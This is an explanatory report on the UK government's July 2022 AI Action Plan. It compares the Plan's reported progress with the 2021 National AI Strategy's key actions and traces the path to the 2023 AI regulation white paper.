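# The UK's AI Action Plan of July 2022

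## The 2021 National AI Strategy and the delivery plan it promised

The UK Government's *National AI Strategy - AI Action Plan* (2022), or AI Action Plan, was a short progress report that ministers issued on 18 July 2022. It listed what departments had done about artificial intelligence since September 2021, when the government launched its ten-year National AI Strategy. Two cabinet ministers signed the foreword: Nadine Dorries, who ran the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), and Kwasi Kwarteng, who ran the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS). The AI Action Plan is a different document from the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025).

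The Plan reported on the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), which Dorries and Kwarteng had also signed. The Strategy came out on 22 September 2021, with the stated aim of making Britain "a global AI superpower" within ten years. The government defined AI loosely as machines doing work that normally requires human intelligence, especially machines that learn from data how to do it.

The Strategy made three assumptions about the coming decade, and each led to one of its three "pillars". Ministers assumed that progress in AI would depend on people, data, finance and compute (the computing power used to train and run AI systems), and that countries would compete hard for all four. The first pillar was therefore investment in what AI development needs. They also expected AI to become ordinary in much of the economy, but to reach every industry and region only if the government acted,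 so the second pillar was spreading its use. Finally, they expected regulation to struggle to keep up with AI, so the third pillar was governing it effectively.

The strategy set a goal for each pillar. Britain was to see significant growth in the number and type of AI discoveries made and commercialised there, gain the most economic and productivity growth from AI, and have the world's most trusted and "pro-innovation" system of AI governance. None of these goals had a baseline or a target figure to define success or failure, which is why the government's promises about measurement mattered so much.

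### Where the Strategy came from

The government had been working towards such a document for four years. In October 2017 the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the AI executive Jérôme Pesenti delivered an independent review on how to grow the British AI industry. Ministers responded in April 2018 with the UK Government's *AI Sector Deal* (2018), an agreement with companies and universities worth up to £0.95 billion, of which up to £603 million was newly allocated and up to £342 million came from existing budgets. A good share of the effort went into skills. The UK Government's *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021) lists 16 new doctoral training centres, £46 million of fellowships for leading researchers, and up to 2,500 places on master's courses that retrain graduates in AI and data science.

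Most of the bodies that matter to the Action Plan also came out of the Sector Deal. One was the Office for AI, a small policy unit that DCMS and BEIS shared. It reported to directors in both departments and answered to both Secretaries of State. Another was the AI Council, an independent committee of experts from industry, universities and the public sector, which began work in 2019 and met quarterly to advise the government. The third was the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government expert body on the trustworthy use of data and AI.

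The UK AI Council called for a national AI strategy in its *AI Roadmap*, published in January 2021. The Roadmap's 16 recommendations drew on the views of Council members and more than 100 other experts. The Council wanted the government to "double down" on its recent investments and to stay adaptable as the technology changed. It pointed to competition from Germany, which had committed €3.1 billion to its AI strategy up to 2025, and France, which had committed €1.5 billion up to 2022. But the Council insisted that the Roadmap was "not a draft strategy". The government could not carry out every recommendation at once, so the Strategy would have to set priorities and dates.

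The Strategy had dates. It is harder to find the priorities.

### The table of key actions

Near the front of the Strategy is a two-page table of "key actions", arranged by pillar and by deadline. Short-term actions were due within three months of publication, which means by late December 2021. Medium-term actions were due within six months, by late March 2022. The rest fell under "next 12 months and beyond", a category with no end date. The PDF edition has 39 actions in all:

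| Pillar | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | 12 months and beyond | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investing in what AI development needs | 3 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Spreading AI to all sectors and regions | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Governing AI effectively | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 10 | 15 | 14 | 39 |

The web edition of the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) lists 38 actions, split 16, 10 and 12 across its three pillars. It has no entry for work with international bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments and experts. It lists an action on research with developing countries under governance, whereas the PDF lists it under investment.

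A second, more important discrepancy is that the web edition gives the middle deadline as "next 6-12 months", while the PDF gives it as six. Under the PDF's deadlines, 25 of the 39 actions should have been finished before the Action Plan appeared, but under the web edition's, departments still had two months left to finish 15 of those. The government seems to have announced the shorter deadline at the launch, since techUK's *UK National AI Strategy launched today* (2021), a summary the trade association wrote that day, gives it as six months.

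The investment pillar was the longest and most varied. Within six months, the government was to publish a review of how much compute the country needed for AI and roll out new visa routes for foreign specialists. Over the longer term, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, was to run a new National AI Research and Innovation Programme to align its funding schemes and connect a national AI landscape that the Strategy described as siloed.

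Under the second pillar, the Ministry of Defence was to publish a Defence AI Strategy within three months, and the Intellectual Property Office was to open a consultation on copyright and patents. The Office for AI and UKRI were later to run a joint programme for industries that had high potential but used little AI. The UK Government's launch press release, *New ten-year plan to make the UK a global AI superpower*, gave energy and farming as examples.

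Under the governance pillar, the CDEI was to publish a "roadmap" for AI assurance, which means checking whether an AI system is trustworthy and telling others the result. The pillar also included a pilot "AI Standards Hub" to coordinate British work on international technical standards, a white paper on regulation due in early 2022, and some work on long-term and catastrophic risks from AI.

Some of these actions are easy to check, such as publishing a defence strategy. Others are close to impossible to check, because the verb is "consider", "support", "explore" or "continue". One long-term action was to "consider what open and machine-readable government datasets can be published", which the government could complete without publishing any. No entry in the table has a sum of money or a numerical target, and most name no responsible department. The 39 actions are not ranked, so a review of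 semiconductor supply chains has the same standing as an update to careers guidance.

The sorting by pillar was also fairly loose. The table puts work on making AI more trustworthy and transparent under the pillar on spreading AI, but the same work appears instead in the list of ten actions at the end of the governance chapter.

### What the government promised about delivery

None of this would have mattered much if the table had been only a summary, with a proper plan to follow, as the government presented it. In the Strategy's introduction, the government described the document as a statement of intent and said that "detailed and measurable plans" for the first stage would follow later in 2021. The closing chapter gave a vaguer date for the plan ("in the near future") but more detail on how ministers would track progress. They would publish quantitative indicators at regular intervals,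 separately from the Strategy, so that the public could see how things were going. The Office for AI would be responsible for overall delivery and monitoring, and would collect opinions from people working in AI. The government would change course if it was falling short.

The AI Council was to help with "holding the government to account on the actions". This was an odd job for a group of advisers who met four times a year, and whose secretariat was the Office for AI, the unit whose delivery they were supposed to scrutinise. An independent committee can still ask difficult questions under such an arrangement, but it would depend on the Office for AI for much of its information.

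The same day, DCMS told Parliament in a written statement, the UK Government's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021), that an "execution and monitoring plan" would track the Strategy's success and the wider effects of AI on the economy, society and government. techUK also told its members that day to expect a "Delivery Plan" after the Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departmental budgets, and said the plan would include the level of investment in AI.

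The National AI Strategy promised a plan for its first stage, a method of monitoring, published indicators, and a funding figure.

### Ten months of waiting

No plan had appeared by the end of 2021. Money was probably part of the reason, because it is difficult to publish a level of investment before it has been settled. That autumn's Spending Review raised public research spending by £5.2 billion, to £20 billion a year by 2024/25, but this was for research of every kind. In January 2022 an MP asked what the Office for AI's budget would be for the financial year starting in April. The BEIS minister George Freeman (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence: Finance*, replied that departments were still working it out. They were also still working out the funding for the new research programme and for the scheme for AI outside London and the South East.

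By February the document had its eventual name. Tom Rodden, the chief scientific adviser at DCMS, showed slides at a Royal Society meeting in London about an "Action Plan" that was "due soon". The slides described it in almost the same words techUK had used for the Delivery Plan, as covering monitoring, delivery and the level of investment. According to Elliott's (2022) record of the meeting in *Delivering the AI Strategy*, Rodden also argued that the country had to add to the £2.3 billion it had invested in AI so far to keep its position. The AI Council had made the same request 13 months earlier.

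Meanwhile, departments were working on some of the actions. At a hearing of the all-party parliamentary group on AI on 14 March 2022, eight days before the six-month deadline, Hall listed a consultation on AI and intellectual property, money for international research on data governance, and the pilot of the Standards Hub. Big Innovation Centre's report of the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence, Policy & Regulation* (2022), also includes a small survey of the group's members, in which 53% said governance should be the priority, 11% investment and 4% the spread of AI, while 32% wanted the three pillars treated equally. The government's table, by contrast, had more actions for investment than for governance. The report doesn't give the number of respondents, so the survey is weak evidence of anything beyond the views of people who join such groups.

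Caroline Gorski, who ran the data science business at Rolls-Royce, made a more practical complaint at the hearing. She thought delivery should not be left to DCMS and BEIS, and wanted Education, Defence, Transport and the Treasury involved. The Action Plan partly reflects this. It has entries for Defence, Transport and the Treasury, but none for the Department for Education under its own name, although related bodies such as the National Careers Service are listed.

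### The Plan as an answer

Ministers clearly meant the Action Plan to be the promised document. In its introduction, the UK Government cited the Strategy's commitment to set out a plan for carrying out its vision, but then offered "an overview of progress". The government had promised a plan for the first stage, to be published near the start of that stage. The Action Plan came out nearly seven months after the end of 2021 and mostly described what departments had already done or announced, with a few sentences under each pillar on what would come next.

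The Plan had even less on measurement. Ministers wrote that they were "committed to developing appropriate metrics" and that work on baseline data about the size of the AI sector was under way. This was the second time the government had promised indicators. Ministers now intended to update the Plan every year and would return to the evidence in later editions. The Plan also gave no total for future investment in AI. It included sums for individual schemes, but its only overall figure was the £2.3 billion spent since 2014, which had already appeared in the Strategy.

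The Plan also had no table matching results to the 39 actions and did not mention the three deadlines. In *UK's National AI Strategy and governance*, a commentary for the law firm Burges Salmon, Tom Whittaker accepted that a lot had happened on governance but found it "not straightforward" to connect the outcomes in the Plan with the actions in the Strategy. If a technology lawyer had trouble doing this, it is hard to see how the AI Council or Parliament could have used the Plan to hold anyone to account.

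The Plan came out at an awkward time, on 18 July 2022. Boris Johnson had announced on 7 July that he would resign as prime minister, and was staying on only until the Conservative Party chose a successor, which it did in September. Damian Collins had recently replaced Chris Philp, who launched the Strategy, as digital minister at DCMS. On the day the Plan came out, the department also introduced a data protection bill to Parliament and published its first proposals for regulating AI. The UK Government's press release, *UK sets out proposals for new AI rulebook to unleash innovation*, was almost entirely about the regulation proposals, with only a short paragraph on the Action Plan towards the end. Hall, by then acting chair of the AI Council, welcomed the approach to regulation in the same release, but her quoted remarks did not mention the Plan or the indicators that were still missing.

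## What the Action Plan reported on skills, compute, data and the use of AI

The Action Plan is about 3,000 words long, whereas the Strategy ran to more than 60 pages. After the ministers' foreword and a short introduction, it consists almost entirely of bullet points under the three pillars. The UK Government published it online as "Guidance", but had presented the Strategy to Parliament as a command paper.

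The first two pillars have 32 entries, 18 on investment and 14 on spreading AI. A typical entry names a department and describes one thing it has done or announced. Most have no date or target, and only seven include a sum of money. These total about £368 million, though they cover different periods. More than half of the total is a single £200 million item for health research, and its entry does not mention AI.

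The Plan's layout makes it hard to check against the Strategy, so Whittaker, the Burges Salmon lawyer, had good reason to complain. Under most themes, the UK Government listed commitments from the Strategy first, then new activity under the words "Since publishing the Strategy". But it listed a review of compute and research on how many businesses use AI as new activity, although the Strategy had already promised both.

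### People and skills

Most of the first pillar was about people. The Office for AI had announced funding for up to 2,000 more scholarships on "conversion courses", master's degrees for retraining that began under the Sector Deal. The scheme already had up to 1,000 scholarships. ITPro's *UK gov funnels a further £23 million into AI scholarships* describes the courses as a route for graduates from outside science and engineering. According to the Office for Students' *Two thousand new scholarships available to boost digital skills*, the scholarships were worth £10,000 each and were for women, black students, disabled students and students from poorer backgrounds. More than 1,200 students had enrolled on the courses in the scheme's first year, over 40% of them women.

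Rishi Sunak, who was Chancellor until July 2022, had already announced the scholarship money at the Conservative Party conference on 4 October 2021, in a speech covered in Times Higher Education's *Rishi Sunak unveils £34 million for AI research and bursaries* (2021). The scholarships accounted for £23 million of the £34 million. In June 2022, DCMS named the Office for Students, the English universities regulator, as the body that would run the scheme, in the UK Government's *New Digital Strategy to make UK a global tech superpower*. The Plan listed the funding and the Office for Students' role as separate entries. No student had yet received a scholarship, because the funding was to start in 2023, but the government had appointed a broker to persuade companies to share the cost. FE News had reported that the appointment was due by April 2022.

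The largest sum for skills was £117 million for Centres for Doctoral Training, university centres that train groups of PhD students with help from industry. The Plan described it as an investment "towards the 16 Centres". Four months earlier, HM Treasury's *Spring Statement 2022* (2022) had said the money would create 1,000 new AI PhDs, building on the 16 existing centres. The Plan omitted that figure, the only number that could have been used to check progress. The first round had cost up to £100 million and also paid for 1,000 PhDs, so the government seems to have intended to keep training researchers at roughly the same rate rather than expand.

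Times Higher Education reported that the other £11 million from Sunak's conference speech was meant to double the number of Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellows from five to ten. UKRI hoped the fellowships would keep top AI researchers in Britain and attract others from abroad. According to the University of Southampton's *Second call for global AI leaders launched at AI UK* (2022), applications for the second round opened on 23 March 2022, and £20 million was available by then.

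The three new visas were older still:

- The Scale-up visa was for people with a skilled job offer from a fast-growing company. The Strategy required the company to have had at least ten employees three years earlier and to have grown by more than 20% a year on average since then.
- The High Potential Individual visa was for graduates of top universities around the world, who would not need a job offer.
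- The Global Business Mobility visa was to give overseas companies more freedom to transfer staff to Britain when setting up or expanding there.

The Plan reported that the Treasury had announced the eligibility criteria for these visas in the October 2021 Budget. For the Scale-up visa, these included a salary of at least £33,000, as Fragomen noted. But Faegre Drinker's *U.K. Immigration* (2021) traces the Scale-up visa to the spring 2021 Budget, and Lewis Silkin (2021) was discussing the Global Business Mobility visa that March. All three visas were in the government's Innovation Strategy of July 2021, according to Richmond Chambers' *Budget 2021*. The government had therefore announced all three before it published the National AI Strategy. The "new" Global Talent Network, a scheme to recruit scientists and technologists from abroad, also dated from the October Budget.

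The remaining entries on skills were smaller. The National Careers Service had added a job profile for AI data scientists to its website. The health department had published a report on how confident healthcare workers were about using AI, as a first step towards training them.

### Data and research costs

The Treasury's reform of research and development tax relief was probably the most useful measure for companies already developing AI. The relief reduces a company's tax bill according to what it spends on research. The reform allowed companies to include spending on data and cloud computing, which matters to AI firms because many rent the machines they use to train their systems. This reform also came from the autumn Budget of 2021, as HM Treasury's *R&D Tax Reliefs Report* records. In March 2022 the Treasury confirmed that all cloud costs of research, including storage, would qualify,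 but only from April 2023.

On data, DCMS had published a framework for making information held by companies and charities easier to use. BEIS had opened a consultation on a national capability in digital twins, digital copies of physical things such as buildings or power networks that sensors keep up to date. The Action Plan also listed £6.8 million for an institute that supports open-source research software and £0.5 million for joint AI research with the United States.

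### Spreading the use of AI

The Defence AI Strategy was the most substantial document under the second pillar. The Ministry of Defence wanted to become the "most effective, efficient, trusted and influential Defence organisation for its size" in AI. It planned to adopt mature AI systems faster, develop new ones, and work more closely with British AI companies and with allies. The government had also responded to the Intellectual Property Office's completed consultation on copyright and patents by proposing to make it easier to analyse copyright material for machine learning.

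The Plan reported £35 million from Innovate UK, the part of UKRI that funds companies' innovation, for businesses to use AI in a wide range of applications. Innovate UK was to publish details over the summer. It had also helped create W(AI)finder, an online directory of AI companies, funders and research groups.

The Office for AI had published two pieces of research. One looked at how AI research becomes a commercial product. The other estimated how many businesses used AI, how many would in future and what they would spend on it. The UK Government press release issued on the same day as the Action Plan quoted a forecast, probably from the second study, that more than 1.3 million British businesses would be using AI by 2040.

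The £200 million for health research was for Trusted Research Environments, secure computer systems on which approved researchers can study patient data without taking copies away. These would help people who develop medical AI, but also many other medical researchers, so it is a stretch to count the whole sum as spending on AI.

The rest of the pillar consisted of departmental projects. HMRC, the tax authority, had begun to write an AI strategy. The Home Office had committed over £7 million to a database of child abuse images, which used AI "in part". The Rural Payments Agency was updating its map of English crops, which uses AI to identify them from satellite data. The health department had put £1.4 million into research on AI and racial inequality, and the Department for Transport was working on the safety of self-driving vehicles. The government's purchasing agency had renewed a marketplace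 for AI suppliers that predated the Strategy. Some of these projects were worthwhile, but departments would probably have done most of them without a National AI Strategy.

### How the results compare with the key actions

The Strategy's table had 27 key actions under these two pillars. Matching them to the Plan's entries takes some judgement, but gives roughly this result:

| Position in July 2022 | Investing in what AI development needs | Spreading AI to all sectors and regions |
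|---|---|---|
| Done | Data framework; digital twins consultation; careers guidance | Defence AI Strategy; copyright and patents consultation; research on the spread of AI |
| Begun or continuing | Research with the US; new visas; research with developing countries; support for PhDs, fellowships and conversion courses; screening of foreign investment | Programme for industries that use little AI; research on trustworthy AI; finding uses for AI across government |
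| Replaced | Compute review | None |
| Absent from the Plan | Skills Bootcamps; research on employees' AI skills; study of funding for growing AI firms; computing education in schools; semiconductor review; open government datasets; National AI Research and Innovation Programme; AI in trade deals | Health AI strategy; AI in the government's Innovation Missions; aid for innovation in developing countries; repository of AI challenges |

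Of the 27 actions, six were done, eight had begun or were continuing, one had been replaced and 12 do not appear in the Plan. The record looks worse against the deadlines in the PDF edition, which made 17 of the actions due by late March 2022. Departments had completed six of those 17, and the Plan has no entry for eight.

Even these counts are fairly generous. The careers guidance was a single job profile. The forecast of how many businesses will adopt AI is not quite the research the Strategy had promised into why they do so. Innovate UK's £35 million may have been the start of the promised programme for industries that use little AI, but the Plan's entry does not single out such industries or give the Office for AI a role. The Plan also gives no publication date for the Defence AI Strategy, so it does not show whether the Ministry of Defence had met its three-month deadline.

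In the Plan, ministers understated their progress on visas. The Strategy had committed the government to "roll out" the new routes, and the Plan mentions only that eligibility criteria had been announced. Yet the government said in a press release the same day that it had "opened up new visa routes".

### Compute: a launch in place of a report

Compute is the clearest example of a missed deadline being reported as an achievement. In the Strategy, the UK Government admitted that British computing infrastructure was falling behind that of the US, China, Japan and Germany. It promised that the Office for AI and UKRI would review AI's compute needs, covering researchers and companies of all sizes as well as the environmental effects. The review was due to be published by 22 March 2022.

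On 23 March, Sunak announced in the Spring Statement that the government would launch a compute review that spring. He launched it on 13 June at London Tech Week. According to the UK Government's *Chancellor launches review of UK’s advanced computing at London Tech Week*, Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice president of research at Google, led the review. The Stack reported that Sunak had promised the panel's report "later this year".

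Unlike the exercise in the Strategy, this review covered the compute needs of the whole economy over the next decade, not just those of AI. Ghahramani also had to recommend solutions, whereas the Strategy had asked only for an assessment of needs. The reason for the change may have been administrative. DCMS had taken over the coordination of policy on large-scale computing in September 2021, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport*, and may have wanted a broader review than the Office for AI and UKRI had planned.

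There is a decent case for the replacement. AI developers share supercomputers with climate scientists and biologists, so it makes sense to plan for their needs together. A review reporting to the Chancellor also had a better chance of getting money. But the change meant a delay of several months when the government already thought Britain was behind.

The Plan lists the launch of Ghahramani's review as new activity and does not mention the Strategy's original promise or its deadline, so anyone who had not read the Strategy would have thought the review was something extra. The same entry refers to a study of the digital infrastructure that AI research needed, led by the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. This study was probably closest to what the Strategy had promised, but the Plan presents it only as evidence for Ghahramani's review.

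### The missing actions

Work on an action could be under way even if the Plan left it out. The best example is semiconductors, because five weeks before the Plan, DCMS had promised a semiconductor strategy by the end of the year, along with a review of supply chains. The Plan's omission of the study of funding for growing AI firms also does not necessarily mean the study was late, because the Strategy gave two dates for it. The table put the work under the six-month deadline, but the list of actions at the end of the chapter gave autumn 2022 as the date for the report.

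Other omissions are harder to excuse. The Strategy had said that a national strategy for AI in health and social care would probably launch in early 2022. The Plan has several entries from the health department, but none is for this strategy. The Plan also has no entry for the open repository of AI challenges, which was supposed to be a public list of real problems for companies and researchers to solve. W(AI)finder lists organisations, not problems, so it does not replace the repository.

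Three of the missing actions were about education: the Skills Bootcamps, the research on what employees need to know about AI, and computing education in schools. This fits with the Department for Education's absence from the Plan.

The most serious omission was the National AI Research and Innovation Programme, which came first in the Strategy's list of actions on investment and still had no settled funding in January 2022. The Plan does not report on the programme as a whole, but it does report that UKRI was increasing its investment in the Alan Turing Institute so that the Institute could coordinate AI research around the country, which had been one part of the programme.

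### What was new

The government said in its press release that the Plan identified "new priorities for the year ahead". The investment priorities were conversion courses, a second round of fellowships, compute capacity and fundamental research. The first three were existing schemes, and applications for the fellowships had opened almost four months earlier. The second pillar had no timetable, only a general intention to look for places where AI could help the government meet its objectives.

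The commitments most likely to be new are among the smaller entries. For example, BEIS planned to set up a group of energy and AI experts to propose projects for cutting carbon emissions, which the government would fund from an existing budget. The Plan gives no announcement dates for the two largest sums under the second pillar, Innovate UK's £35 million and the £200 million for health research, so readers could not tell whether either was new.

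## Regulation and assurance in the Action Plan, and the path to the 2023 white paper

The Plan's third pillar, on governance, has 14 entries and includes the document's most definite promise, a white paper on how Britain would regulate AI. It was also by far the cheapest pillar. Only two entries include a sum: £8.5 million for research on AI ethics and regulation, and £1 million for the Global Partnership on AI. The Strategy had already mentioned what seems to be the same £1 million. Governance mostly involves writing rules and guidance, so the small sums are not necessarily a bad sign.

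The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport set out the thinking behind the white paper in *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), a separate 19-page policy paper published on the same day as the Plan. The Plan has one short entry about it.

### Assurance and standards

The CDEI published its AI assurance roadmap in December 2021, the month it was due. Assurance is meant to help organisations such as hospitals and banks, which usually cannot tell whether an AI system they buy is safe or fair. The Strategy traced assurance services back to accounting and listed audits, impact assessments and certification among their methods. Ministers also expected assurance to become a significant industry, and thought Britain's legal and professional services firms would be good at it.

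An auditor needs something to audit against, such as a technical standard. Industry experts write standards, mostly through international bodies, to set out agreed ways of doing things such as testing a system for bias. Companies generally follow them voluntarily. The pilot AI Standards Hub was meant to help companies use standards and to coordinate British work on them. The Alan Turing Institute led it, with support from the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory. DCMS announced the pilot in January 2022, and the Hub's online platform was due that autumn.

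The government first explained how standards would fit with regulation in the 2023 white paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which proposed three layers of standards. For software that scores job applicants, for example, regulators would start by encouraging the developer to follow risk management standards that suit any industry. The Equality and Human Rights Commission might then recommend a standard on bias, and the Financial Conduct Authority could recommend the same one for software that scores borrowers. Finally, regulators could add standards written for a particular industry. An outside auditor could test the software against all of these, and the developer could use the result as evidence that it treated applicants fairly.

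This would let the government write short, general principles and leave the technical detail to people who understand it. The danger is that companies will pay for flattering audits. In *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023) thought Britain could pioneer AI assurance, partly because the EU had given less thought to how a market for audits would develop. But they warned of "ethics washing" if effective standards and certification schemes did not follow, and noted that the new industry still lacked shared rules.

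### Public bodies, defence and research

The Cabinet Office's digital unit had published a transparency standard in November 2021 for the algorithms that public bodies use. A government-appointed commission on racial disparities had wanted such transparency to be compulsory wherever an algorithm significantly affected decisions about individuals. The Action Plan reported that the first pilots of the standard were complete, but did not say whether public bodies would have to use it.

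In June 2022, about six months after the Strategy's deadline, the Ministry of Defence published "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible", a policy on the legal, ethical and safety questions that military AI raises. The ministry had also launched a Defence AI Centre, which the Action Plan lists under governance even though the Centre's job was to speed up the use of AI in the armed forces.

The £8.5 million was for a research programme on AI ethics and regulation, which the Arts and Humanities Research Council ran with the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body. The programme's stated aim was to build public trust in AI "where it is merited", a sensible qualification that ministers usually left out. The health department had also worked with the Institute on impact assessments for people who want to use health data. This work was one of the plan's few entries about an assurance method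 for a specific purpose.

### The missing work on safety

Of the Strategy's 12 key actions on governance, the Plan shows three as complete (the assurance roadmap, the transparency standard and the defence policy) and five as under way, including the white paper. Four are absent. One was a toolkit to help people take part in writing standards, which the Standards Hub may have absorbed. The rest concerned safety:

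- Setting up "horizon scanning", meaning a regular search for future developments, so that the government would know more about AI safety. This was due within six months.
- Updating the guidance on AI ethics and safety in the public sector.
- Working with national security, defence and leading researchers on how the public sector could help to prevent catastrophic risks.

In the Strategy, the UK Government had been unusually direct about long-term AI risks. Ministers said they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". The term roughly means AI that can do most of what people can but does not share their aims. They made the Office for AI responsible for coordinating an assessment of long-term risks across government. The Plan, published ten months later, did not mention the subject, even to note that work was continuing.

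Some of the work may have gone on in private. But ministers reported that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, was writing an internal policy on ethical AI, so secrecy does not seem to be the full explanation. The policy paper was only slightly better. In it, DCMS asked regulators to focus on real risks rather than "hypothetical" ones, but promised to consider how the government could look out for long-term risks. The March 2023 white paper was more explicit, giving existential risks from artificial general intelligence as an example of what a central government team should monitor.

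### What the policy paper proposed

Britain had no law written specifically to regulate AI. Data protection, equality and financial law each covered some uses, but DCMS thought this coverage was unclear, inconsistent and incomplete, and that regulators' responsibilities sometimes overlapped. For example, the penalty for an unfair algorithm depended partly on which law it broke, because the Information Commissioner's Office could fine organisations for breaking data protection law but the Equality and Human Rights Commission could not fine them for breaking equality law.

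The Strategy had listed three main options: remove unnecessary rules, leave AI to existing regulators, or give those regulators common principles. DCMS chose to keep the existing regulators and add the principles.

It named two characteristics of AI that cause trouble for existing law, rather than defining AI in full. "Adaptiveness" means a system learns from data and does not just follow explicit instructions, so people may struggle to explain why it produced a particular result. "Autonomy" means it can act without a person's continuous control, which makes it harder to decide who is responsible. Each regulator could write a more detailed definition for its own field.

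The six cross-sectoral principles, which built on those of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, were:

- Use AI safely.
- Make sure that it is technically secure and works as designed.
- Make it appropriately transparent and explainable.
- Consider fairness.
- Identify a person or company that is legally responsible for it.
- Give people a way to challenge its results or seek redress.

Regulators would decide what each principle meant in their field, and whether companies had to act on it. DCMS wanted them to try guidance and voluntary measures first. The principles would have no legal force at first, and DCMS did not intend them to create an extensive new set of rights for individuals. The department saw no need for legislation yet, but did not rule it out.

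DCMS illustrated this with an imaginary start-up. The company has built a customer service product on a large language model, a system that is trained on huge amounts of text and can write answers to questions. It wants to sell legal and financial advice, and perhaps medical advice too. It has the technical skill, but it does not know which rules apply and assumes that complying will be expensive, so it holds back. Under the new framework, regulators would issue joint, or at least coordinated, guidance telling the company what they expected, including any licences or named responsible staff it needed. The company could then spend less on lawyers and more on its product.

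The example is good, but it doesn't quite prove DCMS's point. The start-up's difficulty is having to satisfy several regulators at once, and the paper didn't require any of them to issue guidance or agree with the others. The start-up would get clarity only if all the regulators chose to cooperate, had the staff to do it, and reached compatible conclusions.

### Why not copy the EU?

The European Commission proposed an AI Act in April 2021, with a relatively fixed definition of AI and rules modelled on product safety law. In its press release, the UK Government contrasted its plans with the EU's, which it described as giving responsibility to a central regulatory body.

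DCMS rejected a central approach because the same technology can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, so a single list of risks would lead to unnecessary regulation. A fixed list would also go out of date, and a central body would lack the expertise that existing regulators had built up in their own industries. DCMS admitted that its approach would be less uniform, so it wanted common principles.

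The point about fixed rules going out of date proved fair. Roberts and colleagues noted that by spring 2023 EU policymakers were having to revise their draft to deal with large language models. But these models were also a problem for Britain, because they do not fall within any one regulator's remit.

### What people said about it

Industry liked the proposals. In techUK's *Government proposals for UK AI regulation* (2022), Sue Daley of the trade association welcomed the attention to context but urged the government to prioritise finishing the white paper because companies were already adapting to other countries' rules. Policy Connect, which ran the parliamentary group on data analytics, welcomed the Action Plan but said that "key questions remain" about how to achieve this kind of regulation. The parliamentary group planned an inquiry to answer them.

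The government's call for views ran for ten weeks, until 26 September 2022. Officials met 39 stakeholders and received responses from more than 130, including start-ups, large technology companies, regulators and unions. In an annex to the white paper, DSIT, the science and technology department, sorted the responses into six themes: benefits to society, the scope of the rules, the use of principles, central coordination, liability and reporting, and compatibility with other countries. DSIT reported strong support overall, but its summary mostly uses words such as "many" and "some" instead of numbers, so it is hard to know how many respondents shared any particular objection.

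Some respondents thought nobody could enforce principles that had no legal force. DSIT replied that it expected to introduce a legal duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. This was a small concession. A regulator would have to show that it had considered each principle, but could then decide that its industry needed no action, and the duty would not apply to companies.

Respondents made their most practical suggestions about coordination. They complained of expensive confusion when no regulator was clearly responsible for an issue. Some wanted a bigger role for the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, in which the competition, data protection, communications and financial regulators work together. Others proposed a new Centre for AI Governance, or a lead regulator chosen from the existing ones. The Turing Institute had also found a need for better coordination, in a report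 published on the same day as the Plan. DSIT acknowledged the problem and promised to coordinate from within government, without creating a new regulator.

The government had less to offer on liability. Respondents wanted to know who would be legally responsible when an AI system caused harm: the company that built the underlying model, the one that turned it into a product, or the one that used it. DSIT said in the annex that regulators were best placed to begin working this out in their own industries. In the main text, DSIT wrote that it was "too soon to make decisions about liability" and proposed no changes. The imaginary start-up would still not have known whether it or its supplier would be liable for bad medical advice.

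Respondents also asked for explicit references to human rights and the environment. DSIT left both out of the principles because it expected regulators to follow existing law. Many respondents worried that British companies selling abroad would have to follow the strictest foreign rules, which would make flexible rules at home less useful. The government shared the concern and promised to work through international bodies.

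### What changed in the white paper

The white paper kept the basic design but added a good deal to it:

| Subject | Policy paper, July 2022 | White paper, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Six | Five |
| Coordination | Government to look for ways to help regulators cooperate | Seven central functions, at first inside government |
| Legal force | None for now | None at first, then probably a duty on regulators |
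| Foundation models | Language models used as examples | A section of their own, but no specific rules |
| Sandbox | None proposed | A pilot for one industry and several regulators |

DSIT merged the safety and security principles because they overlapped. This left five principles: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress.

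Some of the principles became softer in 2023, although DSIT said it had strengthened them. The 2022 version said that legal liability "must always rest with an identified or identifiable legal person", while the 2023 version called for clear lines of accountability. The new transparency principle also omitted DCMS's suggestion that regulators might ban unexplainable decisions in some high-risk settings, such as tribunals.

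The government had only promised in its earlier policy paper to find out what further mechanisms regulators needed, "if any", so DSIT overstated that proposal when it described it as "a small coordination layer". The new central functions included a register of AI risks across the economy, horizon scanning, checks on whether regulators were applying the principles consistently, and an evaluation of the whole framework. The government would run them at first and might later hand them to an independent body.

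Foundation models are AI systems trained on vast amounts of data, and companies can adapt them to many tasks. They include large language models, which had become much more prominent since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. DSIT conceded that no single regulator was likely to cover language models, but thought it "premature" to take specific action. It did suggest that developers might have to report models above a certain size, which the government could measure by the compute used to train them.

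The sandbox was a scheme to help companies get new products through regulation. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, had recommended one involving several regulators. DSIT preferred to start with tailored advice and perhaps add a safe environment for testing later. It had some evidence that sandboxes work, since the Financial Conduct Authority's had helped more than 800 businesses and got them to market an estimated 40% faster.

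### The case against

The harshest criticism came from a group of legal academics at the University of Bristol. In *Response to the UK's March 2023 White Paper*, Sanchez-Graells summarised their argument that the government had put "innovation first" and treated public trust mainly as a way to get more people to use AI. They objected that ministers wanted to remove barriers to innovation without explaining which existing safeguards had become unnecessary. They also thought that central functions run by ministers would threaten regulators' independence, and that the principles were too vague to deliver.

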